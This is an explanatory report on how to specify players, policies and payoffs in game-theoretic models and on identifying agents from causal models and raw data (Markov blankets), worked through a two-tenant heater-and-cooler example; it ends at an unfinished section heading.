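# Modelling strategic interactions with game theory: specifying agents, preferences and policies, and deriving agents from low-level world models

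## What a game-theoretic model contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each decision-maker depends on what the others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944. Economists now apply it to price competition and auctions, political scientists to elections, and biologists to the tongue lengths of bees, an example mentioned in *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994). To apply it, a modeller must first specify the players, what each can do and how each ranks the possible results.

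Game theory takes the list of players as given. Osborne and Rubinstein call the player the "basic entity" of every game-theoretic model, allow it to be one person or a group, and let its objectives come from outside the theory. But descriptions of the world in terms of particles, circuits, cells or lines of code don't identify which parts are players. A person or procedure must therefore decide which parts count as agents, meaning parts whose behaviour is best explained by their pursuit of some objective.

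The decision matters because agents require a different kind of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of kicking a rock or a person down a hill. In both cases you need to know the mass of what you're kicking and the slope of the ground, but with a person you also need to know what they expect you to do and how they will respond.

### Players, policies and payoffs

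The simplest kind of game is the normal form, or strategic form. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines it by a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preference ranking over action profiles, which are lists of one action per player. Because players rank whole profiles, they can care about others' actions as well as their own, which distinguishes a game from a collection of unrelated individual decisions.

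The textbook section *Representations of Games* notes that an action in the normal form is usually a complete plan covering every contingency, and may even be a whole control program. This report uses "policy" for such a plan, which game theorists call a "strategy". A policy is a full rule for what an agent does given what it observes.

Modellers usually replace each ranking with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number called a payoff. If only the order of the payoffs matters, a player who assigns three outcomes 3, 2 and 1 has the same preferences as one who assigns them 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes matter too, because players compare average payoffs. Payoffs don't have to be selfish, and a player's payoffs should include any concern for fairness or for someone else's comfort.

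A small example will run through everything that follows. Two tenants share a flat. Outside it is 20 degrees. Tenant A controls a heater, which adds 2 degrees when it runs, and tenant B controls a cooler, which takes 2 away. Write h = 1 if the heater runs and h = 0 if it does not, and c in the same way for the cooler. The temperature in the flat is then

T = 20 + 2h − 2c.

A wants 22 degrees and B wants 18. Each tenant loses the square of the gap between T and their ideal, plus 1 for electricity if their own device runs. If only the heater is on, for example, T is 22, so A loses only the 1 for electricity, while B is 4 degrees above their ideal and loses 16. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

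| | B: cooler off | B: cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| **A: heater off** | −4, −4 | −16, −1 |
| **A: heater on** | −1, −16 | −5, −5 |

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a policy that gives an agent its highest expected payoff, given the other agents' policies. Running the heater raises A's payoff from −4 to −1 if the cooler is off, and from −16 to −5 if the cooler is on, so it is A's best response in both cases. The table is symmetric, so running the cooler is always B's best response.

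A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In the flat, only "both on" is a Nash equilibrium. From "both off", either tenant gains 3 by switching on, and when only one device is running, the other tenant gains 11 by switching theirs on. Yet both tenants prefer "both off", where each gets −4 instead of −5. The temperature is 20 degrees in both cases because the two devices cancel each other out when running, but the tenants then have to pay for the electricity.

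This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in the field. In Osborne's version, two suspects each choose whether to stay quiet or inform on the other, with payoffs of 3 for informing alone, 2 if both stay quiet, 1 if both inform and 0 for staying quiet alone. The tenants' payoffs for the corresponding outcomes, −1, −4, −5 and −16, are in the same order. Running the device strictly dominates leaving it off, which means that it gives a tenant a higher payoff whatever the other tenant does. The game is unusually easy because a tenant doesn't need to predict their flatmate's choice.

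A penalty kick is harder to analyze because no pair of definite choices is stable, and either the kicker or the goalkeeper always wants to switch. In *Reasoning with Imperfect Information*, another section of the same textbook, the kicker shoots left or right while the goalkeeper dives left or right. If the kicker shoots right, the chance of a goal is 0.9 when the keeper goes right and 0.3 when the keeper goes left. If the kicker shoots left, the chance is 0.2 when the keeper goes right and 0.6 when the keeper goes left.

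The players can instead use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. Suppose the kicker shoots right with probability p. A keeper who dives right concedes with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), and one who dives left with probability 0.3p + 0.6(1 − p). The keeper will randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at p = 0.4. Likewise, the kicker will randomise only if the keeper dives right with probability 0.3. The chance of a goal is then 0.48, and neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

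Mixing changes nothing for the tenants. If B runs the cooler with probability q, running the heater gains A an average of 3(1 − q) + 11q = 3 + 8q. This is positive for every q, so A never has a reason to randomise.

Every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves this using a map that sends each profile of mixed strategies to the set of profiles made up of best responses to it. Each of these sets is convex, and the map has a closed graph (roughly, a best response cannot stop being one in the limit). By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a map of this kind sends at least one profile to a set that contains it. That profile is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

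The theorem does not guarantee that a game has only one equilibrium or that players will reach one. Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one prefers football and the other shopping. There is one equilibrium where both go to football, one where both go shopping, and a third where they randomise. Knowing all three is not enough for either friend to decide where to go. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no process of adjustment meeting a few minimal conditions converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. They conclude that the concept is an incomplete description of how agents behave in the long run. It seems safest to treat an equilibrium as a state where play could settle, and to ask separately whether play would reach it. Play would reach one in the flat, because a tenant who tries both positions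 of their own switch while the other switch stays put will leave the device on.

### Timing and information

The table leaves out who moves when and who knows what. The extensive form includes both by representing the game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is an action, and each end point has a payoff for every player. If a player cannot tell some branching points apart, the modeller groups them into an information set, and the player's policy must prescribe the same action at all of them.

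Whether two moves count as simultaneous depends on what the players know, not on when they move. If A sets the heater at noon and B sets the cooler at one o'clock without knowing what A did, the moves are simultaneous. In the tree, B's two branching points belong to the same information set.

Now suppose B sees whether the heater is on before choosing. B's policy must cover both cases, so B has four policies instead of two: always run the cooler, never run it, copy the heater, or do the opposite. If B cannot commit to a policy in advance, the only equilibrium has A running the heater and B always running the cooler. Both tenants would gain if B could commit to copying, because A would then get −4 by leaving the heater off and −5 by turning it on, so both devices would stay off. Without that commitment, this outcome is not an equilibrium, because once the heater is off, B gets −1 by running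 the cooler instead of −4 by leaving it off.

In other games, the order of moves produces equilibria that depend on threats. The same textbook has Andy divide two items between himself and Barb, who can accept the division or leave them both with nothing. Suppose Andy must add a small bribe if he tries to keep both items, so that accepting gives him 1.9 and Barb 0.1. In one Nash equilibrium, Barb plans to refuse this offer and Andy, expecting that, shares equally. Yet if Andy did make the offer, Barb would do better by accepting it, since refusing would give her nothing. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring every policy to be optimal after every possible history, including histories that the equilibrium never reaches. A payoff table alone doesn't show which equilibria are subgame perfect, because several different game trees can have the same table.

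Information sets also raise a small version of the problem about players, because the modeller chooses them. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, asks what justifies this choice and offers an alternative from the study of distributed computer systems. The modeller gives every agent a local state, which holds all the information it has access to at a given moment, and describes the system by its possible histories. Two moments then belong to the same information set for an agent exactly when its local state is the same at both. The information sets now follow from a more detailed description, but the modeller still has to specify which agents there are and what goes into each local state.

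### Descriptions without players

A low-level world model describes a situation using equations, a causal graph or a program, without labelling any part of it as an agent. For example, the equation T = 20 + 2h − 2c relates a temperature, T, to two switches, h and c, without representing any tenants.

Many of the methods for finding agents start from a low-level model called a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that specify how they depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) entry uses the example of a gas grill, where one of the equations is Flame = Gas level × Igniter. The flame is endogenous because other variables in the model determine its value, while the igniter is exogenous because its value comes from outside the model. More general versions add random terms for unmeasured influences, such as a draught.

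Such equations are causal because of how they handle interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, which the model represents by replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation alone. If the gas is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If we then force the flame down to 1, the meat comes out rare but the gas stays at 3, because changes travel only from causes to effects. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the same operation deletes the arrows that point into the flame. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) presents both descriptions as the usual account. A softer intervention replaces one rule with another without fixing a value. For example, we could install a stronger heater, so that T = 20 + 3h − 2c.

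In the flat, an intervention that sets h to 1 while the cooler is off gives T = 22. An intervention that forces T to 25, say with a stove, leaves h and c unchanged, because the model has no arrow from the temperature to the switches. A real tenant B might well turn on the cooler at that point, but the equation doesn't represent this response. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) makes the general point that standard causal models do not take rational, self-interested agents into account.

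A causal game is one way to close the gap. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes it as close to a structural causal model, with chance, decision and utility variables. Each decision variable belongs to an agent and has no equation until that agent supplies a rule for it. Once every agent has done so, the result is an ordinary structural causal model, from which anyone can compute the expected payoffs. In the flat example, h and c are decision variables, T is a chance variable, and the two tenants' losses are the utilities.

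*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives a systematic way to build a multi-agent game structure from a structural causal model. The agents' moves are interventions on "agent variables". The construction derives the outcomes of these moves, but someone must already have marked the agent variables in the causal model.

### Three readings of the same flat

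The equation for T fits at least three stories. In the first, two tenants each control one device, and both devices run.

In the second, a landlord controls both switches and wants to maximise the sum of the tenants' payoffs. The sum is −8 with both devices off, −17 with only one on, and −10 with both on, so the landlord turns both off. The landlord is the only player, so this is a decision with no strategic interaction. This reading also assumes more about the payoffs than the first did. Finding the tenants' equilibrium in the table required only each tenant's ranking of the four outcomes, but adding A's payoff to B's assumes that a point of discomfort counts the same for both.

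The number of players makes a difference even when they all want the same thing. Suppose each tenant values the other's comfort as much as their own, so that both now have the sum of the two original payoffs as their payoff. "Both off" becomes an equilibrium, but "both on" remains one too, because a tenant who switches off alone lowers the shared payoff from −10 to −17. The landlord, who can move both switches at once, cannot get stuck at "both on".

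In the third story, an electrician has wired both devices to the mains, so h and c are always 1. Nobody chooses anything, so there is no game. A modeller could still call the heater an agent by giving it a utility function that has the same value for every outcome, since any behaviour maximises a constant function. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this point about every variable in a causal model, and adds that such a description makes no false predictions but no substantive ones either.

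A thermometer reads 20 degrees in all three stories. If the switches show that both devices are running, we can rule out the landlord, but we still can't tell whether the cause is the quarrelling tenants or the wiring. The equation doesn't help either, because it specifies how the temperature depends on h and c but not what determines h and c. The difference matters in practice because someone who wants to stop the waste of electricity should talk to the tenants in one case and call an electrician in the other.

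In most game-theoretic work, the modeller chooses the players, often with good reason, since a person who knows the flat knows who lives there. The choice is riskier for less familiar systems. Kenton and colleagues, writing about machine learning systems, complain that researchers often assume a causal model of the agents without much justification, and that errors at this step can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, object on principle that players are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds. Halpern's treatment of information shows that at least one ingredient of a game can be derived from a more detailed description instead of being chosen by the modeller. It is much less clear whether the players can be derived in the same way or whether the modeller will always have to specify them.

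## Choosing the players and their available policies by hand

Most modellers write a game by hand, starting from a situation they already understand. They choose the question, list the players and their actions, specify who moves when and who knows what, and then build policies from the actions. They often revise earlier steps when later ones reveal mistakes.

### From a situation to a game

Rasmusen (2005), in *The Rules of the Game*, goes through these steps to model whether an entrepreneur will open a dry cleaner in a town that already has one. If the entrepreneur wanted help with financial planning instead, the model would have to predict profits, and details that don't affect the entry decision might matter.

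The players are the two firms. Rasmusen treats customers as part of the environment rather than as players, because they react predictably to prices without trying to change anyone's behaviour. He advises using the smallest number of players that captures the essence of the situation. A recession occurs with probability 0.3, and Rasmusen assigns this event to "Nature", a pseudo-player that moves at random with fixed probabilities.

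In Rasmusen's model, the newcomer can enter or stay out, and the established firm can set a high or a low price. A real newcomer would also have to choose equipment, hire staff and decide whether to start a price war. Rasmusen leaves out the first two because they don't bear on the question, and the price war because the newcomer could never win it. Leaving out the price war relies on a guess about what a sensible player would do, so the modeller does some of the analysis before defining the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that which actions count as available depends on the context and purpose of the model, and that a more refined model may revise the list.

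The modeller next chooses the order of moves. The established firm sets its price after seeing whether the newcomer has entered. If both firms know whether there is a recession, Nature moves first. If only the established firm knows, Nature moves just after the entry decision. If neither knows, Nature moves last, which is the version Rasmusen chooses.

The established firm has four policies, as tenant B did when B could see the heater. The newcomer has only two, because it learns nothing before it moves. The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of situations a player can tell apart. Suppose the two tenants choose again each month for three months and remember everything. Each tenant then has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 distinguishable situations and 2²¹ policies, more than two million. Modellers usually consider a small selection instead of listing them all.

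Observed actions may not reveal which policy a player has. Rasmusen's example is Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936, when France did not fight. If France's policy had been to fight if and only if Germany remilitarised, Germany would have held back, which would have changed the history of Europe, but France still would not have fought.

### Firms, genes and successive selves

Each dry cleaner is one player, although a firm consists of people who may disagree. Rasmusen also counts it as a game when a board of directors designs a stock option plan for its chief executive, and the same company could be involved in both kinds of game. If we want to know whether the company will start a price war, and the board and the chief executive both want to avoid one, splitting the firm into two players adds work without changing the answer. If we want to know why the company keeps buying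 rivals at a loss, the reason may be that the chief executive's pay depends on the firm's size, which a model with one profit-maximising player would miss. It makes sense to split a unit when its parts want different things and can act on those differences in ways that change the answer.

The same test works in biology. An organism usually makes a good player because nearly all its genes reach the next generation through the same offspring, so what helps one gene helps the rest. The t haplotype, a stretch of DNA in house mice, is an exception. A male with one copy passes it to well over half of his offspring because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Two copies usually kill an embryo or leave a male sterile. A model with genes as the players can explain why the t haplotype persists, unlike a model in which each mouse maximises its number of offspring.

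A person may also need to be modelled as several players. Suppose someone counts everything in the future at half its value. For them, the effort of a run is worth −6, and the run brings a benefit of 8 the next day. Running today is worth −6 + 4 = −2, so they stay at home. Seen from today, running tomorrow is worth −3 + 4 = 1, so they plan to go then. When tomorrow comes, they do the same sum and stay at home again. A single player with consistent preferences would not behave like this. A model with a new player each day reproduces the pattern, and also explains why today's player might promise to meet a friend at the park tomorrow, to give tomorrow's player a reason to go. One player is enough to model someone who reliably carries out their plans.

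Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team agency and conditional games*, reject the idea that individual people must be the basic players in economics, since many economic models already give that role to firms, households, governments or teams. They draw on the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that people can switch between asking "what should I do?" and "what should we do?" For instance, defenders in football sometimes run forward together to leave an attacker offside, which works best if they all do it. The right list of players for the same group of people can therefore change.

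Hofmeyr and Ross do put a limit on this freedom. No model describes a situation completely, so several can be acceptable, but they should be compatible where they overlap. If one model treats two bargainers as reaching a joint decision, that decision must correspond to a Nash equilibrium of the model in which they act separately. The flat fails this test as it stands, because the landlord's choice of "both off" is not an equilibrium between separate tenants. Someone who wants to treat the flat as one player has to explain what keeps the tenants from breaking ranks. (The formal conditions for merging players come later.)

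### What belongs to chance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, rocks fall on the second, and cobras live on the third. The risk of death, say 10% from the rocks and 20% from the cobras, doesn't depend on what the fugitive is planning, so both dangers count as chance. But a pursuer waiting on the far bank with a gun is a player, because she will try to work out which bridge the fugitive will choose.

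Treating a player as chance can reverse a prediction. In the dry-cleaning game, if the newcomer enters, the established firm earns 82 thousand dollars on average by keeping its price high and loses 68 thousand by cutting it. It will therefore keep the price high, which makes entry worth 82 thousand on average to the newcomer, so the newcomer should enter. If the established firm cut its price, entry would be worth −118 thousand. Someone who gave each response a probability of one half would therefore value entry at −18 thousand and wrongly predict that the newcomer stays out. In the flat example, the same mistake would not change the prediction, because running the heater is A's best response whatever probabilities are assigned to the other player's actions.

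Plenty of behaviour lies somewhere between a coin toss and reasoning about other people. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, draw an exact line through it. They define a decision rule as a function that takes any payoff table and returns the probabilities with which one agent chooses its actions. A rule is strategic if it meets two conditions:

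- It responds to others. For at least one pair of tables that differ only in the other agents' payoffs, it produces different behaviour.
- It responds to dominance. If an action is strictly dominant in one table and strictly dominated in another, it produces different behaviour in the two.

Wright and Leyton-Brown then give a second description of the line between strategic and non-strategic rules. They call an agent's rule elementary if it gives each outcome a single score, computed from the players' payoffs in that outcome, and chooses using only those scores. They prove that a rule which responds to dominance is strategic exactly when it is not elementary.

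An elementary rule can't be strategic. If its score depends only on the agent's own payoff, the rule can't respond to others' payoffs. If the score combines several payoffs, a technical condition prevents it from encoding them separately in its digits, so some two outcomes that differ in the agent's own payoff get the same score. From these outcomes we can build two payoff tables with identical scores, in which the dominant action of one is the dominated action of the other, so the rule can't respond to dominance. Conversely, a rule that responds to dominance without being strategic must ignore everyone else's payoffs, so it is elementary, with the agent's own payoff as the score.

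Suppose tenant A always picks the action with the better worst case. The worst case is −16 with the heater off and −5 with it on, so A turns it on. This rule, known as maxmin, is nonstrategic because it ignores B's payoffs, but it isn't a chance event, because A's choice depends on A's own payoffs. If electricity cost 13 instead of 1, the worst case with the heater on would be −17 and A would leave it off. A model that replaced A with a fixed probability would be right only until the price rose. It seems best to use chance only for events whose probabilities stay the same when payoffs change, and to model agents like A as rules applied to the payoff table.

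The definition covers behaviour across all possible tables, so one table is not enough to apply it. In the original flat, for example, a maxmin tenant and a strategic tenant both run the heater.

### How the allowed policies decide the prediction

So far the tenants have chosen once. Now suppose they choose every month, with no last month, and each then sees what the other did. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of next month's payoff relative to this month's. It can also represent the probability that the tenancy continues for another month.

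If the only policies are "always on" and "always off", nothing changes, and both tenants run their devices. But suppose a policy can depend on the past. Each tenant adopts the policy of staying off as long as both have always been off, and running their device forever after any breach. If neither breaches, each gets

−4 − 4δ − 4δ² − … = −4 / (1 − δ).

A tenant who breaches gets −1 this month. From then on the other's device is running, the best reply is to run one's own, and each month brings −5. The total is

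−1 − 5δ − 5δ² − … = −1 − 5δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping to the arrangement is at least as good as breaching when −4 / (1 − δ) ≥ −1 − 5δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives −4 ≥ −1 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.75. A tenant who breaches gains 3 once and loses 1 in every later month, so the discounted losses must total at least 3. With δ = 0.9, a tenant gets −40 by keeping to the arrangement and −46 by breaching. With δ = 0.5, the tenant gets −8 by keeping to it and −6 by breaching, so the arrangement fails.

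The threat is credible because once both devices are running, neither tenant gains by switching off alone, but the retaliation must last long enough to deter. If it lasts only three months before the tenants make peace, the losses come to δ + δ² + δ³, which is less than 3 for any δ below 1, so three months is too short however patient the tenants are. Four months is enough if δ is at least about 0.89. The threat also fails if the tenants know the end date. They have nothing to lose after the last month, so both run their devices in that month, which leaves nothing to lose in the month before, and so on back to the start.

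The tenants also need to notice a breach. In the simple model a thermometer is enough, since a breach of "both off" moves the temperature from 20 degrees to 22 or 18. Breaches would be harder to notice in a draughty flat.

With a binding commitment, such as B's commitment to copy the heater, the tenants do not need repeated interaction. To represent a commitment, the modeller adds an earlier move at which a player chooses a rule, or removes some of that player's later actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the story of the Spanish conqueror Cortez, who burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat, and made sure the Aztecs saw him do it. A commitment changes the other player's choice only if that player knows about it. If B secretly wires the cooler to the heater, A will turn the heater on as before and both devices will run. Giving up options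 can also hurt the player who does so. If B sold the cooler, A would heat the flat to 22 degrees and B would get a payoff of −16.

A contract can bind the tenants less completely. Suppose the lease makes anyone who runs a device pay the landlord a fine of 5. "Both off" is now an equilibrium, because a tenant who switched on alone would gain only 3 before paying the fine. But "both on" is still an equilibrium too, because a tenant who switched off alone would lose 11 and save only 5. Leaving the device off is the best response in every case only if the fine exceeds 11.

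Players that are computer programs, or that can delegate their choice to one, may have policies that depend on the other player's source code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model of program equilibrium, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code as input. Each tenant could submit a program that leaves the device off if the other program is identical to it, and runs the device otherwise. If both tenants submit this program, both devices stay off and each tenant gets −4. A tenant who submits anything else will face a running device and get −5 at best. "Both off" is therefore an equilibrium of a game that the tenants play only once.

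This program is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy would set both devices running. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) has a version that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of comparing text. With some small probability ε, the program stays off without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one stays off without simulating. The earlier ones then copy that result, so both devices stay off. A tenant who submits "always on" against this program gets −1 with probability ε and −5 otherwise. The average is −5 + 4ε, which is no better than −4 if ε is at most 0.25.

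Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides the good one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which studies games between programs that can read each other, cites a theorem that Adam Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. In a two-player game with suitable commitment devices, any feasible pair of payoffs can occur in equilibrium if it gives both players at least what they can guarantee themselves. Each tenant can guarantee −5, so there is an equilibrium in which A heats the flat alone one-twelfth of the time and both devices are otherwise off, which gives A −3.75 and B −5. The richer policies make cooperation possible, but the tenants may disagree about which equilibrium to choose.

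The physical flat was the same in all these examples, but the examples differed in whether the tenants would meet again, what they could see and what binding commitments they could make. A modeller who gets these facts about the situation wrong can predict the wrong outcome even with the right players and payoffs.

### The case for taking the players as given

Fallenstein and colleagues objected that players are no more fundamental than rocks or clouds. Probably the best reply is Rubinstein's (1991) argument, in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, that a good game-theoretic model describes the relevant factors as the decision-makers perceive them, which need not match the physical rules of the world. On this view, the list of players isn't a claim about what exists at the level of particles. The tenants think of their situation as a dispute between two people, so giving the thermostat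 a role would make the model more faithful to the physics but a worse description of the dispute.

Rubinstein reads policies in a similar way. He holds that an equilibrium policy describes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. If it were only a plan, it would be odd for it to cover events that the plan prevents. For example, the tenants threaten to run their devices forever, but in equilibrium neither ever does so. That part of A's policy describes what B expects, which is why B stays off.

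*Picking the Right Players* extends the idea to political institutions, where researchers who model democracy as a self-enforcing equilibrium disagree about who the players are. It proposes including only what the players themselves perceive as relevant. Evidence about how participants saw their situation then counts for or against a model.

The level also depends on the question, which strengthens the case. If the same company is one player in a price war and several in a dispute over pay, no procedure can list the correct players by looking only at the company, because someone has to supply the question too.

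Still, we can't apply the perceptual view without already having a list of decision-makers, because we need to know whose perceptions count. This hardly matters for tenants or political parties, because everyone agrees that they are decision-makers and we can ask them what they think is going on. But it is unclear whether a bee, a trading program or a network of cells perceives a situation at all. Rubinstein also gives up prediction, which many modellers want. He denies in his 1991 paper that game theory is an attempt to predict behaviour, and Rubinstein (2026) recalls coming to see economic models as fables, which nobody can test or calibrate. His position is coherent, but not much use to an engineer who has to predict what a piece of software will do next. The case for taking players as given therefore looks strong for people in familiar institutions, but much weaker for unfamiliar systems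 that someone needs to predict or control.

### When the participants see different games

If a game describes how participants perceive a situation, different participants may need different games. A hypergame gives each participant their own perceived game, with its own players, actions for each player, and preferences. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player sees all three actions and the other doesn't realise that scissors is possible.

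Under the usual rules, paper beats rock and draws with paper, so paper is the dominant action in the second player's perceived game. The first player perceives the ordinary game, whose only equilibrium is to choose each action with probability one third. Against paper, this mixture wins, draws and loses equally often, so the second player's blind spot does not lower their expected payoff at first. Once the first player discovers the blind spot, they can win every time by playing scissors.

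Hypergame theorists sort these cases into levels. In a first-level hypergame, nobody realises that the perceived games differ. In a second-level hypergame, at least one participant realises this and can reason about the game the other thinks they are playing. A third level adds beliefs about those beliefs. Hypergame theorists also define a version of Nash equilibrium, which requires a set of policies to be an equilibrium in every participant's perceived game. The rock-paper-scissors example has no such equilibrium, because the first player's equilibrium uses an action that is missing from the second player's game.

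Participants can also disagree about who is playing. Suppose A has a policy of keeping the heater off until B breaches, but B believes that a faulty timer controls the heater and will keep it off. B's perceived game has one player, and running the cooler gains B 3 every month, so B runs it. Next month the heater comes on and stays on. Hypergame theorists call such a result a strategic surprise. A's threat would have deterred a patient flatmate who knew about it, but it couldn't deter B, who didn't know that another player controlled the heater.

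Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that apply hypergames in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics, and found that practical applications often simplify the theory heavily. One reason may be that every extra level multiplies the number of games somebody has to write down.

### Translating written descriptions with language models

Language models might do some of this writing. *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (2024), an early attempt, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate 105 descriptions of strategic situations into formal rules. *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 110 descriptions of five textbook games, each with two players and two actions. Most descriptions avoided the standard stories, so the Prisoner's Dilemma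 might involve two politicians instead of two prisoners. Each model wrote five logic programs per description, and a solver returned any syntax errors for correction.

Almost all the programs were syntactically valid, but fewer described the right game. When the text included numerical payoffs, 86% of each model's programs were correct. Without numbers, the models had to infer payoffs that fitted the story, and accuracy fell to 67% for Claude and 68% for GPT-4o. Both did worst on Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Without numbers, Claude got it right 34% of the time and GPT-4o 30%. A human reader would probably infer that when one player wins, the other loses, but Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some descriptions stated only who wins.

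Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, set the harder task of producing complete game trees for 18 games. The largest was Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with 25 decision points and 30 end points. In their full method, the model first works out which decision points a player can't tell apart, then writes code for the tree and gets error messages back if the code fails. Deng and colleagues generated five trees per game and checked them by hand. The table gives GPT-4o's results with and without the separate first step. Both versions include the error messages.

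| Games | Method | Correct at least once in five | Correct all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 with hidden information | Without first step | 2 | 1 |
| 11 with hidden information | With first step | 11 | 4 |
| 7 without hidden information | Without first step | 7 | 5 |
| 7 without hidden information | With first step | 7 | 7 |

Most of the difficulty was in the information sets. Even with the full method, GPT-4o was fully reliable on only 11 of the 18 games. It correctly translated all 112 simpler descriptions, nearly all of two-by-two games, within two attempts. These figures all come from models released by 2024, so they are better evidence of which parts of the task are hard than of how often a current model would fail.

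Another approach turns a game's rules into a program that can run the game. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has a language model write Python code from the written rules and records of play. A conventional search algorithm then uses the code to choose moves. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such a program must provide. They return the legal actions, whose turn it is (or whether chance moves), the state that follows an action, what each player observes, and the final payoffs. This list is close to the one Rasmusen's modeller fills in by hand.

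One way to check these programs is to play random moves and count how often a program predicts the next state correctly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) argues that a program can pass this test and still be inadequate for playing the game, and examines rules that rarely apply. If the program gets such a rule wrong, its accuracy score barely falls because random moves seldom trigger the rule, but a player who is trying to win may seek out the positions where it applies.

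Deng and colleagues describe a study by Daskalakis and co-authors that goes a little beyond translation. In it, a language model reads a story and adds choices that the characters could have made but didn't. The model therefore supplies some of the available actions, but the characters still come from the story. Textbook games and board games also name their players, so success at translating them is not evidence that a language model could find the players in a description that leaves them out.

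## Finding the boundaries of agents in raw data

Unlike a textbook game, a recording of a physical system usually has no list of players. Suppose someone fills the flat with sensors and leaves them running for a year. This produces a time series, a table with a row for every minute and an unlabelled column for every sensor. Some columns track the weather, some track the switches, and, if the sensors reach that far, some track what goes on in the tenants' brains. To find the players, a modeller has to work out which columns belong to the same agent.

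Most methods for finding agents in raw data look for a boundary. The outside world affects an agent through what the agent senses, and the agent affects the world through its actions. If those are the only two routes, that should be detectable in the statistics of the data.

### The blanket condition

That trace is a Markov blanket, a concept the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables; once their values are known, nothing else helps predict it. In a causal graph, the smallest such set contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) calls these three groups parents, children and spouses.

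The flat example shows why a blanket must include spouses. Suppose each tenant sets their device by tossing a fair coin. We then can't infer anything about the heater from the cooler's position alone. But if we also know that the flat is at 20 degrees, the devices must be both on or both off, so we can infer the heater's position from the cooler's. The heater's blanket therefore contains the temperature and the cooler, even though the cooler belongs to the other tenant.

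To bound a whole agent, we sort all the variables into four groups. Sensory variables (s) carry influence inwards and active variables (a) carry it outwards. Internal variables (i) lie behind these two groups, and external variables (e) are everything else. The sensory and active variables form a Markov blanket if

p(i, e | s, a) = p(i | s, a) × p(e | s, a).

In words, once we know what the agent senses and does, its inside and its outside tell us nothing more about each other.

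Suppose an external bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a sensor copies it correctly 90% of the time, and an internal bit copies the sensor. The internal bit matches the external bit 90% of the time, so the two are strongly related. But the sensor completely screens off the internal bit from the external one, because once we know the sensor's value, we know the internal bit exactly and the external bit adds no information about it.

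Suppose the internal bit bypasses the sensor 10% of the time and reads the external bit directly. It then differs from the sensor only when it bypasses a wrong reading, which happens 1% of the time. Knowing the sensor therefore leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the internal bit. If we also know the external bit, the average uncertainty falls to 0.047 bits. The difference, about 0.034 bits, is the conditional mutual information between the internal and external bits given the sensor, and it measures how much the boundary leaks.

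Real boundaries nearly always leak a little, as when heat passes through walls and skin, so a modeller sets a tolerance and accepts any boundary that leaks less. Our example passes with a tolerance of 0.05 bits and fails with 0.01. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* likewise defines the boundaries of organisms as approximate blankets. The modeller must judge both what tolerance to set and how much data to use. Three unrelated fair coins leak nothing, but if we call them sensor, inside and outside and estimate the leak from 100 tosses of each, the estimate will average about 0.015 bits, enough to fail the stricter test, because it counts chance matches as information. Each extra two-valued variable in the blanket roughly doubles the data needed, because the test compares inside and outside separately for every combination of blanket values.

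### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

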